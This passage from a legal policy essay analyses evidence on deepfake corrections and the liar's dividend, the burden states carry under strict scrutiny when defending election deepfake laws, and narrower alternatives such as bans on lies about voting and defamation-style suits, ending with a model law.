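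In another experiment, a fact-check made people less likely to believe a deepfake video of a politician, but they still thought less of the politician. The experiment, reported in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), surveyed people in the United States and the Netherlands in three waves. It had over 3,000 participants and dates from 2021, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The clips had visible glitches, so even fairly poor fakes did harm that a fact-check did not undo.

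It is unclear why the two experiments disagree, but the content of the fakes may be one reason. Dan's fakes suggested scandals, while those in the other experiment showed politicians making radical right-wing statements. A fact-checker can say that a scandal never happened, which leaves little to hold against the politician. But a viewer who has watched a fake extreme speech may form an impression of the politician's character that doesn't depend on the exact words. This is only a guess, and the wording of the fact-checks may matter just as much.

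However, the harm to reputation largely faded within a week. For a fake released in June, that matters more than the failure of the fact-check, provided nobody keeps repeating the fake. A sponsor who shows a deepfake every evening in a paid ad could renew the damage. A recording posted 36 hours before the polls close leaves far too little time for the harm to fade.

In the homemade deepfakes study's follow-up with 300 people, researchers explained that the scandals were invented and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But this is close to an ideal correction, because the people who made the fakes admitted it directly to everyone who had seen them. Voters rarely hear from the forger, and the candidate's opponents may dispute the correction.

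None of these experiments gave the same correction before, during and after the same deepfake, so they can't show when a correction works best. In the three-wave experiment, which comes closest, a media-literacy message before the video did almost nothing, while the fact-check afterwards at least reduced belief. But the two differed in content as well as timing, because the first was about fakes in general and the second was about a particular video.

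Combining a warning with a correction may help. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment on a misleading AI-generated article, in which a warning that AI systems make mistakes did not work by itself but made a later correction more effective. Together, the warning and correction eliminated the article's influence. The article was text, so the result might be different for video.

The source of the correction could matter as well. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning seemed to come from the social media platform, and viewers who decided that a video was fake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, more often than the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 who recognised the fake mentioned the video itself, and only six mentioned the warning. As visible defects disappear, people will have to rely on the correction alone, so these experiments may overstate how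 well warnings work against the best current fakes. A trusted source could make up for some of that. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings can work even when the fact-checker has a known political leaning.

### When the politician is the liar

A candidate's quickest answer to a forged recording is to say that it is fake. A guilty candidate can say the same about a genuine recording, and any benefit from this lie is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that measured this benefit among 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Most then read a response the researchers had written for the politician.

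One response claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents for spreading a false story. Among participants who read about the remark in text, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, compared with saying nothing. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed the politician after no response, compared with 32% to 34% after one of the false claims. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

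The same claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each claim against video twice, and only one of the four tests showed a gain. In that test, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the politician blamed opponents. Participants seem to have trusted the video more than the politician.

If saying "it's a deepfake" does little for a guilty politician, that is reassuring, but it may do equally little for an innocent one. Schiff and colleagues suggest that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" for honest politicians. Their experiments therefore weaken the argument that a fast denial is an adequate answer to a convincing video.

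People may have become more willing to doubt video since 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the lie, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the lie were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

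That difference doesn't necessarily mean the lie raised the ratings at all, because an apology admits the offence and may have lowered them. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they couldn't separate the two effects. Their analysis also attributes only 0.20 of the 1.22-point average difference to people mistaking the video for a deepfake. They collected the data in early 2024, and few participants would have known the politicians.

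Schiff and colleagues used text to compare a false claim of misinformation with an ordinary denial. They found no statistically significant evidence that the false claim was more effective. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore come from simple denial, which politicians relied on long before deepfakes.

Whichever result is right, bare denials are weak support for the counter-speech argument. A denial protects an innocent candidate only if voters believe it, and then it would protect a guilty one too. Independent proof avoids both problems, but only if the candidate has it in time.

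### Making people doubt real recordings

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows a risk in teaching the public to look out for fakes, one of the alternatives the Hawaii court considered. The generic warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt when the video was fake, but it also reduced belief when the video was real, from 2.18 to 1.49. It did not make people more likely to identify the deepfake. They became less willing to rely on any video, which helps a politician filmed taking a real bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings altogether.

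A specific warning attached to a real video by mistake had a similar effect. Participants who read it gave an average guilt rating of 1.29. Guilt ratings fell less in the third experiment, and that fall could have been due to chance. Still, a fact-checker who hurries to label the bribery recording risks helping a guilty candidate if the recording is genuine.

Other experiments found that people became more doubtful but no better at detecting fakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British test in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People who saw only real videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a fake. An earlier experiment used a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. According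 to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, people who saw deceptive versions were no more likely to believe the insult than people who saw the full video, which reveals the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. Teaching voters to suspect fakes may mostly give them a reason to dismiss recordings they dislike.

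In experiments, falsely calling real political material fake has done limited damage. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that labeling an authentic political speech misinformation or disinformation made it less credible for at least three days but did not change people's views on the policies it discussed. Schiff and colleagues found no loss of trust in the media when a politician falsely claimed fakery, compared with when the politician stayed silent. But these experiments exposed people to only one or two such claims. A voter in a long campaign could see dozens, which might have a larger cumulative effect or might lead people to stop noticing them.

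In these experiments, media-literacy lessons mostly did not help voters tell real recordings from fake ones, which a judge should consider before counting such lessons as a less restrictive alternative. Fact-checks of particular videos have a much better record, as long as they are correct.

### Persuading people and reaching them

The bribery recording shows how much these findings matter compared with delays in getting a correction to voters. In the earlier six-hour estimate for a note that appears after 15 hours and reaches 30% of earlier listeners, about 230,500 people do not see the note before the polls close. About 163,000 people see it, either with the recording or afterwards.

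Suppose the recording would turn 5% of its listeners against the candidate if nobody corrected it, and that a correction removes 60% of that effect. The 60% is only an illustration, because Clark and Lewandowsky measured judgments of guilt, not votes. The candidate would then lose about 14,800 votes, 11,500 among people who never saw the correction and 3,300 among people who did. A correction that persuaded everyone it reached would save only those 3,300. Shortly before a vote, then, most of the lost votes come from people the correction doesn't reach, and even Dan's encouraging result would not rescue the candidate.

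If the forger instead posted the same recording in June and the correction eventually reached 90% of the 400,000 listeners, continued influence would be the larger problem. At the same percentages, the candidate would lose about 7,200 votes among people who saw the correction and 2,000 among people who didn't. But that calculation assumes the harm lasts until November, and in the three-wave experiment most of it disappeared within a week. A state that wants to restrict fakes so far ahead of an election would need evidence that the damage persists, or that someone keeps renewing it.

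## Who must prove that counter-speech would not be enough

If a forged recording comes out the day before an election, most of the voters the candidate loses because of it will probably never see a correction. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove this. Challengers only have to name a plausible alternative to the law, such as counter-speech, and the state must then show that the alternative would fail. Because the evidence on corrections is mixed, who bears the burden of proof can decide the case.

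### What the state must show

The Supreme Court explained the rule most fully in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), a case about cable television. Operators scrambled sexually explicit channels for households that had not paid for them, but some pictures and sound still came through. To protect children, Congress required operators to block those channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night hours, although 30 to 50% of adult-program viewing took place before 10 p.m.

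Another section of the same Act let subscribers ask for a free block on any channel. The government argued that this alternative had failed, because fewer than 0.5% of subscribers requested a block in over a year. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, considered three explanations: blocking might not work well, subscribers might not know about it, or the stray pictures might not be much of a problem. Kennedy concluded that "the tie goes to free expression", because the government had to prove the first explanation and its evidence fitted the third equally well.

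A state could have the same trouble with Community Notes. X shows a note on only about 15% of the misleading posts for which someone proposes one. That looks like failure, but challengers can reply that a better system would do more. The state might object that it cannot order X to improve the system. The federal government made a similar argument in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), where it defended a law on web pages harmful to minors by saying that filters were not a real alternative because Congress could not make people use them. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this argument little weight because Congress could encourage people to use filters. The Court also faulted the government for offering no "specific evidence" that filters were less effective than the law.

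In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had asked the justices to accept its legislature's prediction of harm, which it based on competing psychological studies. Justice Antonin Scalia refused, writing that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The studies mostly showed correlation, and the state's main researcher had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict.

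Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggested that *Brown* set the bar for social science "perhaps too high". Their concern applies to deepfakes, because a legislature that cannot act on predictions may have to wait until a fake damages an election. But a much lower bar would let a state restrict speech whenever it found an expert who predicted harm.

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Massachusetts law that barred most people from entering 35-foot zones around abortion clinics. The Court considered the law content-neutral, so the state did not have to use the least restrictive means, but the state still had to prove that alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". Massachusetts said it had tried prosecutions and injunctions, but it could not identify one prosecution in at least 17 years, and its latest injunctions dated from the 1990s.

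The crowding in *McCullen* also occurred mainly at one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the law created buffer zones at clinics across the state. A deepfake law that applies for 120 days before an election because of what might happen in the last two days has a similar problem.

### Two cases that asked for less

In *Burson v. Freeman*, a case about Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places, the plurality applied strict scrutiny but did not make the state prove with data that a smaller zone would fail. It relied on history, common sense and the fact that every state had some such restriction.

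Judges Mendez and Park both cited *Burson* for the state's interest in protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence", but neither gave the state the lighter burden of proof. A footnote in *Burson* supports them by limiting that burden to cases where speech interferes with the act of voting itself. The footnote requires more specific findings for laws aimed at influence over voters' choices, such as the ban on election-day editorials in *Mills v. Alabama*. The bribery recording influences voters' choices, so *Burson* would help a state much less against it than against a fake announcement that a polling station has closed.

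*McCullen* gives another reason for the result in *Burson*. Voter intimidation is hard to detect, and state law generally kept police away from the polls, so officials could not rely on catching offenders. A state could apply that reasoning to robocalls and private messages, which may go unnoticed until after the vote, but it fits a public post on X less well.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) may help the states less than it first appears to. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three under intermediate scrutiny, so Texas did not have to show that filters would fail. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that checking ages burdened adults only incidentally.

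The analogy to *Paxton* works only for a deepfake law aimed at speech the state may already forbid. A state defending such a law might argue that nobody has a right to defraud voters and that a label burdens satirists only incidentally. But AB 2839 and Act 191 went well beyond fraud and defamation, and the *Paxton* majority kept strict scrutiny for laws that directly target protected speech. Mendez and Park both ruled after *Paxton* and did not cite it. For laws like these two, the state must still prove, as *Playboy* requires, that counter-speech would not be enough.

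### What the experts said in California and Hawaii

California's expert, Alvarez (not the defendant in *United States v. Alvarez*), submitted a written declaration. Judge Mendez relied on it in his 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California to find that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep some from voting. On narrow tailoring, he noted Alvarez's view that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert, Ayers, replied that Community Notes and Grok were already "scalable solutions being adopted". Mendez concluded that California had "no substantial evidence" that less restrictive measures would be infeasible or ineffective.

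That conclusion seems odd given that the state had filed an expert's declaration on the subject, but it makes more sense if the two experts were discussing different kinds of counter-speech. Mendez summarised Alvarez's point as being about replies by governments, whereas Ayers described tools that platforms and their users operate. A judge could accept Alvarez's point as summarised and still not know whether private counter-speech would fail.

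But a tool is "scalable" if it can handle many posts, even if voters do not see its answers before they vote. Notes usually appear after most of the sharing has happened, and Grok's quick replies often have small audiences and are unreliable on AI-generated video. Ayers's evidence, as Mendez quoted it, was therefore weak support for the claim that counter-speech works against deepfakes, but it was enough for the challengers to win because they did not have to prove that claim.

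Alvarez also gave evidence for Hawaii, saying that deepfakes are "highly realistic" and sticky, and can spread too quickly for counter-speech to work after their release. According to Park's order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, the challengers' expert, Lucas, replied that written misinformation is also convincing, sticky and quick to spread, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces both engagement with misinformation and its spread.

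The comparison with written misinformation does not show that counter-speech works, because if written lies are just as hard to correct, counter-speech may fail against both. But the comparison still helps the challengers, since under *Brown* a law is suspect if it restricts one medium and leaves equally harmful material in others alone. The evidence that written misinformation is equally harmful is divided. Dan found that fake videos did more harm than text, while Barari and colleagues found no clear difference.

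Lucas's point about fact-checking and Alvarez's point about speed are both well supported. The experts therefore disagreed partly about how much protection is enough, a legal question neither could answer.

They agreed more about teaching people to recognise fakes. Lucas thought media literacy and political knowledge would probably do more than bans. Alvarez accepted that better media literacy can make people more likely to identify deepfakes, but said it would take "a larger investment of resources" than a ban. Park replied that a state may not restrict speech to save money or effort.

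Alvarez probably conceded too much. Neither the media-literacy message in the three-wave experiment nor the generic warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment helped people tell real videos from fakes, but both studies came out in 2026, after the parties had filed their evidence. A state with such research in its record could argue that media literacy doesn't work, not just that it costs more.

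### A dispute of fact or a failure of proof

When the two sides' experts contradict each other on an important fact, a court normally holds a trial. On summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion and must not weigh it. Park stated that rule, but twenty pages later she wrote that "despite the competing evidence", targeted counter-speech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative". This reads as though she had weighed the experts and preferred Lucas.

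Mendez's wording fits the rule better, because "no substantial evidence" describes a failure of proof. If the state bears the burden of proof and has too little evidence for any reasonable judge to rule in its favour, a trial would be pointless. But Mendez had already called counter-speech a less restrictive alternative in the 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, before either expert's declaration was in the record. He seems to have started from the doctrine and found nothing in Alvarez's evidence to change his mind.

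The tie in *Playboy* also came after a full trial. Applying the same rule on summary judgment is harsher on the state, because it loses before it can cross-examine the other side's expert. At a trial, California's lawyers could have asked Ayers how long a note takes to appear and how many people see the post before it does.

Neither state did much to get a trial. Both filed their own motions for summary judgment, and Hawaii argued that the parties had no genuine dispute about the facts. A trial might not have saved either law, because Hawaii offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate and both judges found the statutes too vague. The counter-speech finding was one of several reasons for each result, and it is among the weakest. Another court could agree that both laws were invalid without accepting that counter-speech works against deepfakes.

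Failing narrow tailoring now has greater consequences in the western states. Park was unsure whether she could strike down a law that discriminated by content without comparing its valid and invalid uses. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states including California, Hawaii and Montana, answered that question in *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen*. *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) quotes the court as saying that "the analysis ends" if a content-based restriction fails strict scrutiny, so nobody can enforce it. A state can therefore lose its whole law, including its use against malicious forgers, because it failed to rule out one alternative.

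### Minnesota's excluded expert and Montana's silence

Minnesota lost one of its two experts before a judge considered his opinions on deepfakes. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford, had used the AI model GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock said he had failed to check the citations but stood by his conclusions.

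The attorney general asked to file a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider Hancock's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* (2025). She accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not object to using AI for research. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and the judge wrote that its fake citations shattered "his credibility with this Court".

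Provinzino admitted the declaration of the other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington, as general background. The challengers had objected that West was giving a legal opinion when he described the shortcomings of counter-speech. She disagreed, writing that whether counter-speech works against deepfakes "is not a legal standard" but a fact that bears on how well the law fits its purpose. If she is right, a serious conflict between experts should be resolved at trial, which is a reason to doubt Park's approach in Hawaii.

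Provinzino denied the preliminary injunction the same day, without having to decide whether West's evidence was strong enough. After the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial, the challengers asked the full court in March 2026 to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. Hancock's exclusion applied only to the injunction request, so Minnesota could still offer better evidence later.

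Montana apparently did not dispute that counter-speech was a less restrictive alternative, as Monforton and Schulman told the court. Montana had argued in its brief that its law was clear because reasonable people could usually tell whether something was a deepfake. The challengers replied that, if so, counter-speech should work very well. Montana's argument is plausible for crude fakes, but it doesn't apply to the convincing forgeries that best justify a law.

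### How well counter-speech must work

The U.S. Supreme Court has described the standard in several ways. *Playboy* refers to a "feasible and effective" alternative, while the test in *McCullen* is whether the alternatives would fail. In *Ashcroft*, the Court took the *Playboy* test to be whether the alternative would be "as effective as" the restriction. These descriptions can lead to different results for counter-speech.

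In the earlier estimates for the bribery recording, if it is released on the eve of the vote, a note added after 15 hours reduces the candidate's loss by 25%, from about 19,700 votes to 14,800. If it is released in June, a correction that reaches 90% of listeners reduces the loss by 54%, from 20,000 votes to 9,200.

A ban saves votes only if it deters forgers or leads someone to remove the recording in time. A ban that only deterred forgers would have to deter more than a quarter of them to do better than the correction on the eve of the vote, and more than 54% to do better than it in June. Nobody has measured how many forgers a ban would deter.

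But candidates can still answer fakes when a ban is in force, so if the ban deters even one forger in 100, the two together protect voters slightly better than counter-speech alone. A court that took "as effective as" literally would never accept counter-speech as an alternative. Justice Breyer made a similar objection to the majority's reasoning in *Ashcroft*. He argued that filters already existed when Congress passed the law, so relying on them meant doing nothing new, and doing nothing is always less restrictive.

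A more sensible test is how much harm would remain if the state relied on counter-speech and did what it could to strengthen it. *Brown* suggests that the state must tolerate some of that harm. The video game industry's voluntary ratings already kept many violent games from children. Breyer, who dissented there too, noted that about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for people 17 and older. Scalia called this remaining access a "modest gap" and thought that filling it could hardly be a compelling interest.

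In the June example, 10% of listeners never see the correction, a gap that a court could fairly call modest. On the eve of the vote, about 59% of those who hear the recording do not see the correction before the polls close. It would be hard to call that gap modest, even though the 20% in *Brown* is not a legal threshold and misleading a voter is a different harm from selling a child a game.

Neither Mendez nor Park said how many voters counter-speech would have to reach, or distinguished the final days of a campaign from the months before. On the current evidence, a state would probably fail to show that counter-speech is inadequate months before an election, but it has a much better case for the last day or two.

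### The record a state would need

A state that wanted to meet the burden would have to collect most of its evidence before passing the law. The record should include:

- **Real cases with times.** For each forged recording, the state should establish when it appeared, when the first denial and the first independent proof followed, and roughly how many people had heard it by then.
- **A serious trial of the alternatives.** Election officials could run a rapid-reply service during one election and measure how many voters it reached. Otherwise challengers can say, as in *Playboy*, that counter-speech failed only because too few people knew about it.
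- **Attempts to use existing laws.** The state should show how long defamation and fraud cases over fakes took, and why they did not help before the vote.
- **Experiments on persuasion.** These should compare corrections of a recording with corrections of the same lie in text, after realistic delays.
- **Evidence that the ban would help.** *Brown* requires a restriction to be "actually necessary to the solution", which is hard to show if anonymous forgers would ignore it.

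Suppose a state documents 20 forged recordings over three elections. Twelve appeared more than two weeks before the vote, and independent proof that they were fake reached most of the people who had heard them. Eight appeared in the last three days, and three-quarters of their listeners voted without seeing any such proof. That record would support restricting convincing forgeries for the three days before a vote and count against restricting them for 120 days.

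Few states will have 20 cases, and fakes sent in private messages may never be counted. States could pool their cases, though a court might ask how far evidence from a robocall in New Hampshire applies to a video in Hawaii.

Deterrence may be the hardest part to prove. Researchers could compare the number of forgeries in states with and without bans, but an online fake can come from anywhere, and states with more forgeries may be more likely to pass a ban. Prosecutions would provide more direct evidence, but when Stewart and Littau looked, they found no sign that any state had enforced its political deepfake law.

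## Laws limited to voting lies, fraud and proven injury

A state that cannot collect that much evidence could pass a narrower law. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez suggested that California punish only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only demonstrably false statements about details like the date and place of voting. He also suggested letting only candidates sue, and only when unprotected false speech had harmed them. Such laws would resemble existing ones on fraud and defamation, so a state might not have to prove that counter-speech would fail. But a 2026 appeals court decision makes a ban on lies about voting less secure than Mendez implied, and none of his suggestions would do much to counter the bribery recording before the polls close.

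### Lies about how to vote

The best authority for banning lies about voting procedure is a footnote by Chief Justice John Roberts (2018) in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing at polling places, but Roberts wrote that a state "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The footnote did not decide the case, and it leaves open what such a ban could cover.

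Mendez relied on Eugene Volokh's distinction between lies about voting procedure and lies about candidates. Voters who hear a lie about a candidate can weigh it against everything else they know and still vote, but those who believe that the polls close at 10 p.m., when they close at 8, may lose their chance to vote. A ban on false closing times also leaves people free to say whatever they like about the candidates.

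Hawaii already had a law of this kind when it passed Act 191. As the challengers argued in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026), the state's election fraud statute prohibits knowingly spreading false information "about the time, date, place, or means of voting". It also covers false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, so it would apply to a fake like the Irish news bulletin about Catherine Connolly. It would not cover the bribery recording, which contains nothing about how to vote or who is running.

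### The text-to-vote images

Federal prosecutors have used a much older law against lies about voting. Section 241 of the federal criminal code, which dates from the years after the Civil War, makes it a crime to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in exercising a federal right. In November 2016 Douglass Mackey, who had 51,000 Twitter followers as "Ricky Vaughn", posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. Prosecutors charged him more than four years later. A jury convicted him in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

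In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed with anyone else to deceive voters. Other users had discussed similar images in a private Twitter group he belonged to. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 messages concerned the scheme, and no evidence showed that he had read them. Mackey said he had found his images on 4chan, a public message board.

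The court assumed, without deciding, that lies about voting can violate section 241, and it did not rule on the First Amendment. The decision therefore leaves open whether the government may punish such lies. Both sides accepted that Mackey would not have violated section 241 by posting the images on his own, so someone working alone with voice-cloning software would also escape the statute.

The case also includes an unusually successful example of counter-speech. Clinton's campaign noticed similar images and contacted its text-messaging company on October 29, before Mackey posted his. By November 2, people who texted the number were getting an automatic reply saying that the advertisement had not come from the campaign. About 5,000 people texted "Hillary", and about 98% of them received the warning. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had stopped anyone from voting properly.

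That correction worked so well because the lie told people to contact a number, and the company that controlled the number could reply to them. A lie about when polls close would not give officials a list of the people it had misled.

### An appeals court limits the footnote

Minnesota's ban closely follows the *Mansky* footnote. In the 60 days before an election, it prohibits people from spreading information they know is materially false with the intent to stop someone else from voting. The statute mentions the time, place and manner of an election and the rules on who may vote. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Defendant Ellisons Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the state argued that requiring both knowledge and intent limited the ban to unprotected speech. The ACLU of Minnesota also supported the state in its *Amicus Brief filed by American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota*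 (2025).

The challenger was the Minnesota Voters Alliance, which had also brought *Mansky*. A Minnesota statute lets people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison. The Alliance believes the state constitution makes them wait until their whole sentence is over, including any supervised release, and it wants to say so publicly.

On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit sided with the Alliance in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Judge David Stras (2026) read the *Mansky* footnote as allowing such bans only where the First Amendment otherwise permits them. He wrote that fraud is unprotected because a listener acts on the lie and is harmed as a result. Minnesota's law did not require that anyone believe the lie or miss a vote, so he applied strict scrutiny and held that the law probably failed as applied to the Alliance's speech.

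Counter-speech was again the less restrictive alternative. Minnesota has contact details for everyone on supervised release, so it could call, text or email them about their rights. Stras also thought the law covered too little, because it punished people for telling eligible voters that they could not vote but not for telling 16-year-olds that they could.

The facts favoured the Alliance, since its alleged lie was an opinion on a disputed legal question. People cannot reasonably disagree about when the polls close. But Stras also pointed out that the Supreme Court protected Xavier Alvarez's lie about receiving a medal, which is just as certain a fact. In the seven states under the Eighth Circuit, even a ban on false statements about polling hours will therefore probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

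It might pass, because officials would not know who had seen a false closing time on social media and would have only hours on election day to find out. The ruling is also narrow, since its preliminary injunction protects only the Alliance and its members. The court found words such as "impede" and "interfere" clear enough, which should reassure legislators after Mendez and Park rejected standards based on likely harm or risk as vague.

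A legislature could satisfy Stras by requiring proof that someone relied on the lie and lost their vote as a result. That would make the law much more like a fraud statute, but much harder to use. Mackey's prosecutors could not identify one such voter, even though thousands of people had texted the number.

### Penalties for the New Hampshire calls

Regulators, prosecutors and voters did not need a special deepfake law to take action against Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls. They used laws on telephone calls, voter intimidation and impersonation, with mixed results.

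| Proceeding | What the law covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fine, September 2024 | False caller ID, used to defraud or cause harm | $6 million |
| State criminal trial, June 2025 | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal |
| Federal civil suit, November 2025 | Voter intimidation, recorded calls without consent, and calls that hide or misstate their source | $7,500 for each of three voters, and an injunction |

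The FCC based its fine on nearly 10,000 calls with false caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, settled with the agency for $1 million. At his criminal trial, Kramer testified that he had paid a magician $150 to make the recording and wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a "straw poll" that the national Democratic Party had not approved, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Jurors do not give reasons, so the acquittal doesn't show whether they accepted that argument or had some other doubt.

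The League of Women Voters and three voters won their civil suit against Kramer despite his acquittal. They sued under different statutes and had to meet a lower standard of proof, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025). Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law. The magistrate recommended tripling the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Center Square reported that the district judge accepted her recommendations.

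All three voters had realised the call was fake, and they all voted. The federal Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" voters, so the three did not have to show that the attempt had worked. The two companies that placed the calls conceded in a settlement that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters.

The judgment is a weak precedent, though. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court took the allegations against him as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and other courts disagree on that question.

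These laws worked partly because most of them cover how a call is made and who seems to be making it, and the clearest lie in this call was the fake Biden voice. A ban limited to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting might not have covered the message. It correctly said that the primary was on Tuesday, then urged people to "save your vote for the November election". That wrongly implied that they could vote only once, but Kramer could have defended it as a clumsy appeal to skip a primary.

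The same laws would do little against the bribery recording. The telephone rules do not apply to a post on X, and a confession to bribery gives people a reason to reject a candidate, not to fear voting. If the forger also played the recording to voters in automated calls, the telephone rules might apply to those calls.

### Suits by the candidate

The candidate could sue for defamation, and legislators who want a special law for forged recordings could copy four of its limits.

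A politician suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about whether it was true. A voter who shares the bribery recording because it sounds real would not be liable.

The recording must also give a false impression of fact. This rule does not cover a parody that reasonable viewers recognise as parody, however insulting. AB 2839, by contrast, could cover a video that seemed authentic in some respect, even if it fooled nobody.

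The candidate would have to prove actual injury, not a risk of it. Nobody can trace lost votes in a secret ballot, but other losses leave records. If the candidate spent $200,000 on advertisements denying the bribe, and two donors withdrew because of the recording, a court could measure those losses even if the candidate won.

Finally, only the person in the recording could sue. Mendez thought the most significant difference between AB 2839 and traditional law was the "almost boundless" range of people who could sue. A rival campaign could use such a rule to overwhelm a satirist with lawsuits.

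These limits protect speakers well, but they delay any remedy until after the vote. The candidate has to identify the forger, gather evidence of injury and prove what the forger knew. Two weeks after the New Hampshire primary, the attorney general announced that investigators had traced the calls to a company. Kramer did not contest the civil suit, but the judgment against him still came 22 months after the primary.

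### Why courts resist fast orders

The candidate might instead ask a judge on Monday afternoon to order the recording's removal. Courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Such an order forces a person to stay silent or risk punishment for contempt, even if a later court decides that the speech was lawful, whereas a law that punishes speech afterward at least lets the person speak first and defend the speech at trial.

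Minnesota's law on voting lies allowed such orders whenever there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to break it. Stras called this "a prior restraint of the worst kind". The standard was low, an order could last indefinitely, and an official could obtain one and then wait until the election was over. Because the law applied for only 60 days, a preliminary order would in practice be final. Hawaii's Act 191 also allowed orders against anyone "reasonably believed to violate" it.

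Suppose a judge hears the candidate's request at 6 p.m. on Monday, ten hours after the bribery recording appears. The anonymous forger does not attend, so the judge has only the candidate's denial and perhaps a hurried expert report. If the recording is genuine, an order would hide a real confession from voters until after the vote. If it is fake, about 274,000 of the 400,000 listeners would already have heard it, assuming as before that the number of new listeners halves every six hours. An order against the forger also would not bind strangers who had already copied the recording.

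A judge could quickly declare that the recording appears to be fake without ordering anyone to remove it, and news outlets could report the finding before the vote. But the declaration could be wrong, and it would raise the same problem as the Driehaus case in Ohio, where a preliminary official finding hurt a speaker who never got a final decision.

### A model law

A legislature could combine a criminal ban on lies about voting with a civil claim over forged recordings. In plain words, the law might read:

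1. No one may knowingly spread a false statement about when, where or how to vote, or about whether a candidate is still running, in order to mislead voters. Opinions about who has a legal right to vote are exempt. Only a public prosecutor may bring a case.
2. A person may sue someone who publishes a fabricated recording of them as genuine. The publisher must have known that it was fabricated or had serious doubts that it was real.
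3. The recording must give a false impression of fact about that person, and a reasonable viewer who saw it as the defendant presented it must be likely to believe it.
4. The person must prove actual injury, which may include the reasonable cost of answering the recording. No one else may sue.
5. No court may forbid anyone to publish the recording before a trial has established that it is fabricated.

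The law would apply to any method of fabrication, so a skilled impressionist would be as liable as someone using AI. The civil claim would protect everyone, not only candidates.

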